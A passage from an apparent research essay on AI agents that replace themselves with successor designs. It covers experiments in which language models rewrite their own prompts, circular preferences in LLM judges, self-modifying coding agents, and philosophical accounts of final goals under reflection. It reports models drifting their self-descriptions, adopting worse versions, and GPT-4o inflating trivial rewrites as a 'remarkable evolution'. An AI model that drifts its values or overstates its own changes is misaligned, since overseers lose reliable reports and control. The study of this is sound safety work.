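| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 13.7 | 16% |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 17.7 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 18.0 | 4% |

Whether models stopped also depended on their instructions. They ended 15 of the 18 runs that had no assigned goal, but only 7 of the 18 in which they were told to improve themselves. Stroganov extended one of GPT-4o's improvement runs to 101 versions to see whether it would eventually stop, but it was still making changes at the end.

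Of the experiments described here, these runs come closest to a long replacement path. If the model that edits the prompt only reads it as a document, it judges every version by much the same standard, which comes from its training. If the model also works under the prompt, each version can change the standard it uses to judge the next.

Adopting a version also differed slightly from approving it in a pairwise comparison, because the model knew which version was new and had written it. Stroganov therefore repeated some of the comparisons from the improvement runs without this information. The model answered one of its own test questions under the old prompt and again under the new one. A judge with the old prompt then picked the better answer, and its verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the order of the answers was reversed.

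| Model | New version better | Old version better | No reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |

GPT-5.1 often adopted versions that did worse by the standard of the prompt they replaced. GPT-4o rewrote large parts of its prompt each time, and about 30% of the distinct words in a typical version were new, but the judge found no reliable difference in any of the 20 comparisons. GPT-4o described one change as a "remarkable evolution", though the change mostly replaced adjectives and section titles. A rule that required a clear gain, confirmed in both orders, would have blocked all 20 of the sampled changes. Claude's better results come mostly from its first versions, which replaced an empty prompt. Its few later changes were evenly split between better, worse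 and no different.

The stated values changed much less than the wording. Stroganov found that honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred in the prompts of all six models, even after more than 100 changes. Other features did change, at least in the runs about happiness. GPT-4o began one by describing itself as an AI without human emotions, but by the tenth version it had removed every reference to AI. Grok-4 kept its name in two of its three happiness runs but called itself Lumen in the other. All three used the same model, starting prompt and instructions, so chance differences in Grok-4's drafts were enough to lead to different endpoints.

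None of this shows whether the paths went in circles, because the blind comparisons covered only neighbouring versions. Testing for a cycle would require the model to compare distant versions, such as 20 and 60. GPT-4o might well be unable to tell them apart, in which case its run would be a random walk among near-equals.

Some runs in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* came closer to a changing standard by letting the coding agents edit their own values. After 15 rounds on a programming contest problem, agents that began with openness scored about 557,000 on average when they could edit their values, compared with about 572,000 when their values were fixed. Agents that began with conservation averaged about 537,000 when they could edit their values, up from about 512,000 with fixed values. The other four groups, including two controls, showed no detectable difference.

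Similar scores don't mean similar values, and the experiment didn't measure whether the revised statements came to resemble each other. The agents also didn't have to compare the old statement with the new one before adopting it.

Repeated rewriting can make texts more alike even if nobody approves the changes. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) describes experiments in which language models passed a text along, rewriting it each time. The positivity, toxicity and difficulty of the texts drifted towards typical levels. The values that recur in the self-written prompts may therefore reflect what these models tend to write, in which case approval would have little effect on where the chain settles.

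### Do models have circular preferences?

Most of the direct evidence on cycles comes from models judging other models' answers. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two OpenAI models, both since superseded, compare three other models' answers to the same instruction. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were inconsistent in about 4% of cases when the three models clearly differed in quality, and in about 8% when they were of similar quality. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was 21 to 23% throughout, close to the 25% that random verdicts without ties would produce.

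Part of the problem was that the judges favoured answers in a particular position, even though the researchers showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results. Changing the judge's instructions doesn't seem to help much, since *ELSPR* (2025) reports that six prompt templates brought only limited improvement. *Who can we trust?* (2026) cites another 2025 paper, *TrustJudge*, that also found preference cycles in model judges.

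When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all the instructions, the inconsistencies largely disappeared, and they found no cycle among 20 models. An agent that tests each candidate successor on many tasks should therefore be less likely to cycle than one that tests it on only a few. On average, GPT-4o tried each new version of its prompt in fewer than three conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 in about 14.

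Mazeika and colleagues (2025) also tested whether models' preferences are consistent. They had 23 language models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, then fitted a statistical model in which each outcome's utility varies randomly around an average. The fit was good, and better for larger language models. Average utilities form a single ranking, so a good fit makes widespread cycles unlikely. But the method treats choices that don't fit as noise, and these could include a few stable cycles.

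A more serious limitation is that the ranking can depend on what the model is doing. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models make the same choices with no task and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of 50 outcomes stayed the same, but the rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another changed by a factor of about 2.5 in the median case. Changing the task also shifted rankings of countries on matters such as culture or beauty, far more than rewording the question did.

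A model whose preferences change with its task could follow a circular path if it assessed one candidate while fixing code and the next while writing a report. The same could happen to Regenwetter and colleagues' professor, whose ranking changes with the day of the week. Holding the task constant would remove this source of cycles. However, Trhlik and colleagues' models chose between countries and outcomes, and their preferences between designs might be more or less stable.

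### Accepting changes by a score

A self-improving system can avoid cycles by recording each design's score on one fixed test and accepting only designs with higher scores. If it retests designs for each comparison, chance can make the rankings inconsistent. A design that solves 50% of a large set of tasks could easily outscore one that solves 51% on a small sample.

Some well-known systems don't require each new version to improve on its parent. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code. It archives every version that runs and can still edit code, even if that version scores no higher than its parent, and any archived version can become the parent of a later one. A line of descent can therefore pass through worse versions before reaching a better one. After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50% of the problems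 on a standard software benchmark, compared with 20% for the original. A variant that chose parents greedily reached about 40%, so insisting on the best design at each step may lead to a worse final version.

A rising score also guarantees nothing about features the test doesn't measure. In these experiments, only about half of the new versions kept the basic ability to edit code. The Darwin Gödel Machine screens out the rest, but a system that selected versions only by score might adopt one of them if it did well on the test. The chain would then end at a design that can't replace itself, even if it would prefer a replacement.

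## Does an order-dependent endpoint mean that the agent has no determinate final goals?

The agent that chooses among designs A, B and C by counting criteria ends at C if the offers come in one order and at B if they come in another. This might suggest that it never really wanted either. Political theorists have argued over the same inference about electorates for more than forty years.

### Riker's case against the popular will

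The political scientist William Riker drew this conclusion about voters in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982). He defined populism as the view that policy should be what the people want, and that people are free when their wishes are law. He concluded from results like McKelvey's that "what the people want" often refers to nothing. According to Mackie, one of Riker's main critics, Riker's conclusion came close to orthodoxy.

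Ingham (2013) sets out the argument in *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*. Suppose that respecting the popular will requires at least that a government not adopt a policy if an overwhelming majority thinks it a serious mistake and prefers another available policy. If the options are to escalate a war, end it or carry on as before, and citizens' rankings form a cycle with large enough majorities, the government breaks this requirement whatever it does.

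Riker called the results of voting arbitrary. *Can populism be defended?* explains that he meant the result can't reflect the true structure of the preferences, because any rule that prevents cycles has to break them somewhere, and different rules can break them differently. He did not mean that the result is random, or even unpredictable.

Riker also had an argument from manipulation, quoted in *Riker and the Mathematician's Fallacy*. He claimed that manipulated outcomes are meaningless because they were manipulated, and that the rest are meaningless because nobody can tell them apart from the manipulated ones.

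Part of this applies exactly to an agent. If a final goal must be a design the agent judges at least as good as every other, the agent with the cycle has none.

The argument from manipulation carries over less well, because hidden manipulation makes an agent's goals hard to discover without removing them. Someone who finds the agent at B can't tell from this whether it prefers B to A. It in fact prefers A, and anyone with a record of the offers, or the means to rerun the comparisons, could find that out.

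Riker's point about rules is also somewhat weaker when applied to an agent. A society can choose among voting rules, none of which is obviously the right one, whereas an agent's way of combining its criteria is part of the agent. If it really does count criteria instead of adding up scores, counting is how it judges. The way it would repair the cycle is still arbitrary.

### Do the replies to Riker help the agent?

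Mackie's *Democracy Defended* (2003) argues that majority cycles are rare in real politics, and that the theorems' predictions are false because laboratory committees tend to settle down. Ingham replies that this confuses two kinds of cycle. A *static* cycle is a pattern in preferences, in which majorities prefer B to A, C to B and A to C. A *dynamic* cycle is a series of decisions that returns to its start. The theorems concern preferences, and the experimenters deliberately gave some committees preferences that left no option unbeaten. The committees' settling doesn't show that there was no static cycle.

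An agent may keep design A for years only because nobody has offered it C, which can make its goal look settled. An observer can also mistake a dynamic cycle, in which A hands over to B, B to C and C to A, for cyclic preferences, even though each design follows its own consistent ranking.

The post on the mathematician's fallacy objects that Riker treats the mere possibility of static cycles as reality, and adds that political opinion turns out to be roughly one-dimensional. Ingham thinks nobody knows how common static cycles are. A study by Regenwetter and colleagues found no conclusive evidence of cycles in large electorates, but it covered short lists of options. Ingham sees more reason to expect that no unbeaten option exists when options vary continuously in several ways, as budgets do. There is less need to guess about an agent, since somebody could run the comparisons.

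Other critics of Riker hope that deliberation might lead people to agree on what they disagree about. Ingham answers that agreeing on which two dimensions matter doesn't remove the cycles, and that people would have to agree that only one matters. In an experiment by Cynthia Farrar and colleagues, deliberation brought preferences closer to a single dimension, but the group already had an unbeaten option before deliberating.

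Suppose an agent reflects in this way, and its three criteria have ideal points at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). If it comes to care only about the first feature, the median ideal value is 0. If it comes to care only about the sum of the two features, the median is 1. Either way it now has a best value to aim at, but its reflection produced that goal, and a different line of thought would have produced another.

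Another reply attacks Riker's alternative to populism, the view that elections need only allow voters to remove officials. Ingham imagines a rule under which an incumbent loses only if a challenger wins a majority and a hundred dice all come up six. Removal is possible, so the rule passes Riker's test. But to explain what is wrong with the rule, we have to say that officials should respond to what voters want, an idea Riker had rejected. Jules Coleman and John Ferejohn, in *Democracy and Social Choice* (1986), and later Mackie also criticised this part of Riker's theory.

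An agent may cycle among three designs, A, B and C, that all rank above a thousand others. When it is at A, it refuses all thousand every time they are offered, and the obvious explanation is that it prefers A. Anyone who says the cycle shows that the agent has no real preferences has to explain those refusals in some other way.

### Four accounts of a final goal

Whether the agent has determinate goals depends on what a final goal is. To compare accounts of final goals, suppose the original agent makes every comparison from blueprints, each of which specifies one weight for curing diseases and one for preserving forests. A negative weight means working against a project. Under one criterion the best finished agent does neither, under another it only cures diseases, and under the third it only preserves forests, so the ideal points are again (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The six-vote path from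 (0.3, 0.3) to (−1, −1) then turns an agent that mildly favours both projects into one that opposes both.

On the simplest account, an agent's final goals are what it prefers now, regardless of what it will be offered later. Order dependence then matters only if it comes from a cycle in the agent's present comparisons, and often it doesn't. The chooser that adds a bonus to the option it holds can end at 4 or at 6, depending on the order, but it definitely values 6 more. The Gandhi with K = 190 would most like to lose 26% of his reluctance to murder, even though a series of single pills would take all of it. If an agent's comparisons do form a cycle, this account still determines which of any two designs it prefers, but doesn't identify a design for it to aim at.

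On another account, the agent's final goals are those of the endpoint it would reach. Ingham finds a political version in Thomas Hobbes, who held that the will of the people in a democracy is whatever the popular assembly enacts, and that outside the assembly there is only a crowd, which has no will. This view makes sense when everyone accepts the procedure's authority.

This account makes less sense for an agent whose offers come from somebody else. By offering C before B, that person would make it true that the agent at A had B as its goal all along. The Gandhi with K = 190 would already have the final goals of a man with no objection to murder. An agent that circles forever would have no final goals. Goals can still be determinate on this account, since there may be a fact about which offers will come, but that fact is outside the agent.

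A more cautious account counts as the agent's determinate final goals only **what all the reachable endpoints share**. It borrows from *supervaluation*, a way of dealing with vague words. "Bald" has no exact cut-off, but we could draw one in many places, such as at a hundred hairs or at a thousand. A sentence is definitely true if it is true wherever we draw the line. A man with 500 hairs is then neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald, but it is definitely true that he is either bald or not bald.

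In the chain that always ends at either M, which maximises speed, or N, which maximises accuracy, neither speed nor accuracy is definitely the starting agent's goal, but its goal is definitely one or the other. The agent also definitely favours a candidate that is better on both.

The account can also cover ways of repairing a cycle. The three smallest repairs of the cycle among A, B and C give the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. These rankings don't all agree on the order of any pair, because each of the agent's present verdicts holds in only two of them. If the repairs don't change the agent's other verdicts, all three rankings still put the thousand inferior designs below A, B and C.

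The last account identifies an agent's final goals with **a set of options** instead of requiring a single goal. One candidate is the *top cycle*, the smallest set whose members all beat everything outside it. Another is the *uncovered set*, which excludes a design if some rival beats both it and everything it beats. The table applies the accounts to two agents, one that starts at A and one that can reach any pair of weights.

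| Account | A, B and C above a thousand worse designs | Weights for cures and forests |
|---|---|---|
| Present preferences | A verdict on each pair, but no best design | A verdict on nearly every pair, but no best design |
| Endpoint | A, B or C, depending on the offers | Any weights, depending on the offers |
| Shared by all endpoints | None of the thousand | Nothing |
| Top cycle | A, B and C | All weights |
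| Uncovered set | A, B and C | A region inside the triangle of ideal points |

The accounts nearly agree when reach is limited, but they differ sharply when it is global, and two of them then give an answer that is hard to believe. All three criteria rank (0.3, 0.3) above (−1, −1), so if this agent wants anything, it wants not to oppose both projects. But a path leads to (−1, −1), so the endpoints don't all share this aim, and the top cycle contains every option, including (−1, −1).

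Supervaluation, properly applied, doesn't have this result, because not every way of drawing the line for a vague word like "bald" is admissible. A cut-off that counted a man with a full head of hair as bald would misuse the word, even though we could reach it by adding one hair at a time without noticing a difference. McKelvey's paths are a little like that, since each step brings almost no gain on the winning criteria. A design isn't an acceptable reading of what the agent wanted just because a chain of small steps leads to it.

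The uncovered set is one way to specify the acceptable readings. It lies inside the triangle, because if every criterion ranks y above x, then y beats x and everything that x beats. Every point in the triangle is better than (−1, −1) on all three criteria. The set still leaves a real choice open, since it contains both (0, 0), which does nothing for either project, and (0.5, 0.5), which gives each half weight.

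Other rules would pick other points. For example, minimising the total squared distance to the ideal points gives (1/3, 1/3). The agent's pairwise verdicts don't determine which rule is right, so Riker's complaint still applies on a smaller scale, although no sensible rule would choose (−1, −1).

On this account, an agent can therefore have a nearly exact goal even though, by McKelvey's theorem, it can reach every design. An uncovered design can be reached from the centre of the yolk in at most two replacements, so it lies within 4r of the centre. With 101 ideal points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, 4r is about 0.06.

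### Reflection as a replacement path

Many philosophers define what is good for a person as what that person would want after ideal reflection with full information about the lives open to them. This resembles the endpoint account, except that the steps are lessons and experiences instead of arbitrary offers. If what the person ended up wanting could depend on the order of those steps, the definition would have the same problem.

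Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (summarised by the writer gwern in *Against utilitarianism*), argues that the approach is unworkable. To judge between lives, the ideal judge needs to know what each is like from the inside. If it lived them one after another and remembered them, it would come to each new life already changed by the earlier ones. If it instead forgot each life before starting the next, its verdicts might conflict, and when its memories returned it would need some further standpoint from which to weigh those verdicts.

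Gwern thinks the argument depends on requiring that the judge never make a mistake, which is more than we ask of any other moral theory. Gwern describes a thesis by Stephen Campbell in which the judge compares lives in pairs and uses a points system to resolve ties and cycles. That would give an answer, but the points would determine the winner wherever there is a cycle.

Allowing for mistakes also helps only if there is something to be mistaken about. David Enoch (2005) makes this point with a watch. We charge a watch's battery so that the watch will show the right time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery would do no harm. Likewise, if an agent's goal is whatever it ends up wanting, no order of experiences can be the wrong one.

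Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, answers Enoch and defends idealising desires. He says that idealising is meant to give people an accurate idea of what their options would be like. He compares it to a careful test of which ice cream somebody likes best. The testers have the person cleanse their palate between flavours, and they vary the order in case the taste of toothpaste spoils the first one.

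Averaging over many orders works for ice cream because the person has a fairly stable taste, and averaging removes the toothpaste's interference with it. But averaging over many runs of the chain that ends at M or N wouldn't reveal an underlying preference for either, because the proportion of runs that end at each depends on the offers.

Norlin (1995) reviews an argument by the philosopher Connie Rosati about whether lives are more like ice cream or more like M and N. Eating liquorice ice cream doesn't change our tastes, but a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness each require a different sort of person. Rosati argues that a judge who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so adaptable that it had no personality of its own on which to base a preference. Norlin replies that Rosati hasn't shown such a judge to be impossible, and that her argument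 doesn't affect theories that require only as much information as the person is capable of having.

That more modest requirement makes the reflecting person easier to recognise, but it could make order matter more. Someone who can take in only some of the facts may learn different ones depending on where they start.

### Where reflection converges, and where it merely stops

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should act on coherent extrapolated volition, meaning what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster and "had grown up farther together". His definition, quoted in *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applies only "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges". The proposal therefore works much like supervaluation, because the AI acts on what the different lines of reflection have in common.

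A commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* adds that philosophers use theories of ideal advisers to try to say what is good, whereas Yudkowsky's proposal is a method of approximating it. A method can succeed without answering every question, as long as it answers enough of them to be useful.

How much converges may depend on how the method works. A contributor to the discussion in *CEV* warns that the further we extrapolate people's wishes, the harder it becomes to make them cohere. The discussion also includes a proposal to combine people's wishes first and extrapolate afterwards. The order can change the result. Suppose three people want budgets of 1, 2 and 9 million, and the group adopts the median. Reflection would move the first person from 1 to 8 and leave the others where they are. If they reflect first, the group adopts the median of 8, 2 and 9, which is 8. If they combine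 first, the median is 2, and it stays at 2 because reflection doesn't change the wish of a person who wants 2.

Stuart Armstrong's *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* identifies a more general weakness. Someone revising their morality stops when it is consistent and they no longer feel any urge to change it. This test judges the final morality by its own standards, and the initial values play no part. Armstrong thinks such processes have many possible stopping points, so passing the test is little evidence that the result is good.

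He also expects errors to make the process stop too soon. Suppose somebody is trying to reconcile preserving cultures with individual freedom, which is difficult. If they drop either value at any point, the problem becomes much easier, and the lost value is unlikely to return. Early errors also have the most time to grow. Both effects make the order of reflection matter, even if each person starts with the same values and sees the same arguments.

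One commenter under Armstrong's post describes a case very close to a replacement path. You improve your life step by step, through fame, company or drugs, and each state is better than the last. After a while you might compare your present state directly with the one you started from and find it worse. The commenter suggests that no single scale of value would then fit the states.

Another commenter questions whether there should be a stopping point. No society has reached a final set of values, and if values are partly an adaptation to circumstances, they will keep changing. We might do better to ask what sort of process we want. On that view, an agent could have determinate goals about how it changes without having any about where it ends up. For example, it could have the goal of never dropping a value by accident.

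Armstrong's suggestions include reducing errors along the way and not going too far from the starting point. Requiring the final design to beat the original in a direct comparison helps limit that distance. This rule uses the starting values to help judge the final design, which a test of consistency alone doesn't do.

### Choosing how to reflect

If different ways of reflecting lead to different goals, something has to select among them, and the natural candidate is the agent's present views about reflection. For example, it might trust careful argument over vivid experience, or want to hear both sides of a question before deciding. But these views can conflict just as its other preferences can. Three criteria for a good method of reflection could rank methods in a cycle as easily as three criteria for a good design could rank designs in one. The agent's views on reflection could also be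 mistaken by its own standards, for instance if a method it trusts turned out to discard something it cherishes.

Asking which method the agent would choose after reflecting well doesn't help, since we would first have to say what reflecting well is. It also isn't enough that the resulting agent approves of the method that produced it, because M and N would both pass that test.

The agent might also decide on a goal. It can treat its possible future selves as advisers, give some more weight than others, and refuse to follow any whose conclusions it finds repellent. Such a decision would create a goal where there was none, so it couldn't get an existing goal right or wrong. If the agent with the cycle chose to reverse the verdict that C beats A, it would have a determinate ranking from then on, but it wouldn't follow that this had been its real ranking all along.

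### Rejecting most endpoints

An agent's goals can be partly settled. It may definitely reject most of the endpoints it could reach while leaving a few open. This is probably the best answer to anyone who concludes that an agent wants nothing because it could end up anywhere.

A commenter under gwern's post makes the same point about lives, arguing that a good account of well-being needn't rank every pair of them, just as a good definition of baldness shouldn't separate two heads that differ by a few hairs. If some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and some recommend another, the two lives may be incomparable.

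The agent that weighs cures against forests can be led to any design in the plane, but it would reject almost all of them in a direct comparison with what it has now. From (0.3, 0.3), the designs that would win such a comparison form three small lens-shaped regions with a total area of about 0.19. The triangle of ideal points has an area of 0.5, and the plane of reachable designs is infinite.

Losing a direct comparison isn't always decisive, though, since A, B and C each lose to one of the others. The thousand inferior designs lose to all three, and (−1, −1) loses to every design in the triangle. These rejections, unlike those among A, B and C, don't depend on where the agent starts.

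An agent can rule out nearly every possible goal and still be left with goals that could lead to very different futures. For example, it may be settled only that the agent wants either speed or accuracy, or that it wants either to do nothing or to pursue two large projects at half strength. The answer to Riker's argument therefore gives us more reason to think that the agent has goals than to be confident about what it will do.

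An agent can also end up in a state that it definitely rejects. The original Gandhi with K = 190 definitely doesn't want to lose all his reluctance to murder, but he loses it anyway if he judges one pill at a time.

### Indeterminate or merely unpredictable?

An agent with determinate goals can have an unpredictable endpoint, and a predictable endpoint doesn't require determinate goals. In the table, both agents start at C. The consistent agent ranks A above B and B above C, and the cyclic agent is the one that counts criteria.

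| Agent | Offers | Can an observer who knows the agent predict the endpoint? | Does the agent have a best design? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | A and B, in any order | Yes, A | Yes, A |
| Consistent | One of A and B, at random | No | Yes, A |
| Cyclic | B, then A | Yes, A | No |
| Cyclic | A and B, in random order | No | No |

The cyclic agent in the third row keeps C when offered A directly, but moves to A if it is offered B first and then A. Anyone who knows its comparisons and the agenda can predict this with certainty, yet A is not what the agent most wants. This is why Riker could call a result arbitrary without calling it random.

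Learning more about the offers makes the endpoint predictable, but it doesn't make the agent's goals determinate. In the second row, an observer could name the endpoint after learning which offer was coming, and could say which design the agent would like best even before that. In the last row, learning the order would reveal the endpoint, but the agent would still have no design it liked best.

An agent that is indifferent between B and C, valuing them exactly equally, may end at either depending on the order of offers. Its goals are still determinate, since both options serve them equally well. A slight improvement to B should make this agent prefer B, whereas an agent for which B and C are incomparable may still prefer neither.

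Different endpoints from the same start are therefore weak evidence about goals. In Stroganov's runs, for example, chance could have led Grok-4 to different final prompts whether the model had a favourite among them, was indifferent between them, or had circular preferences.
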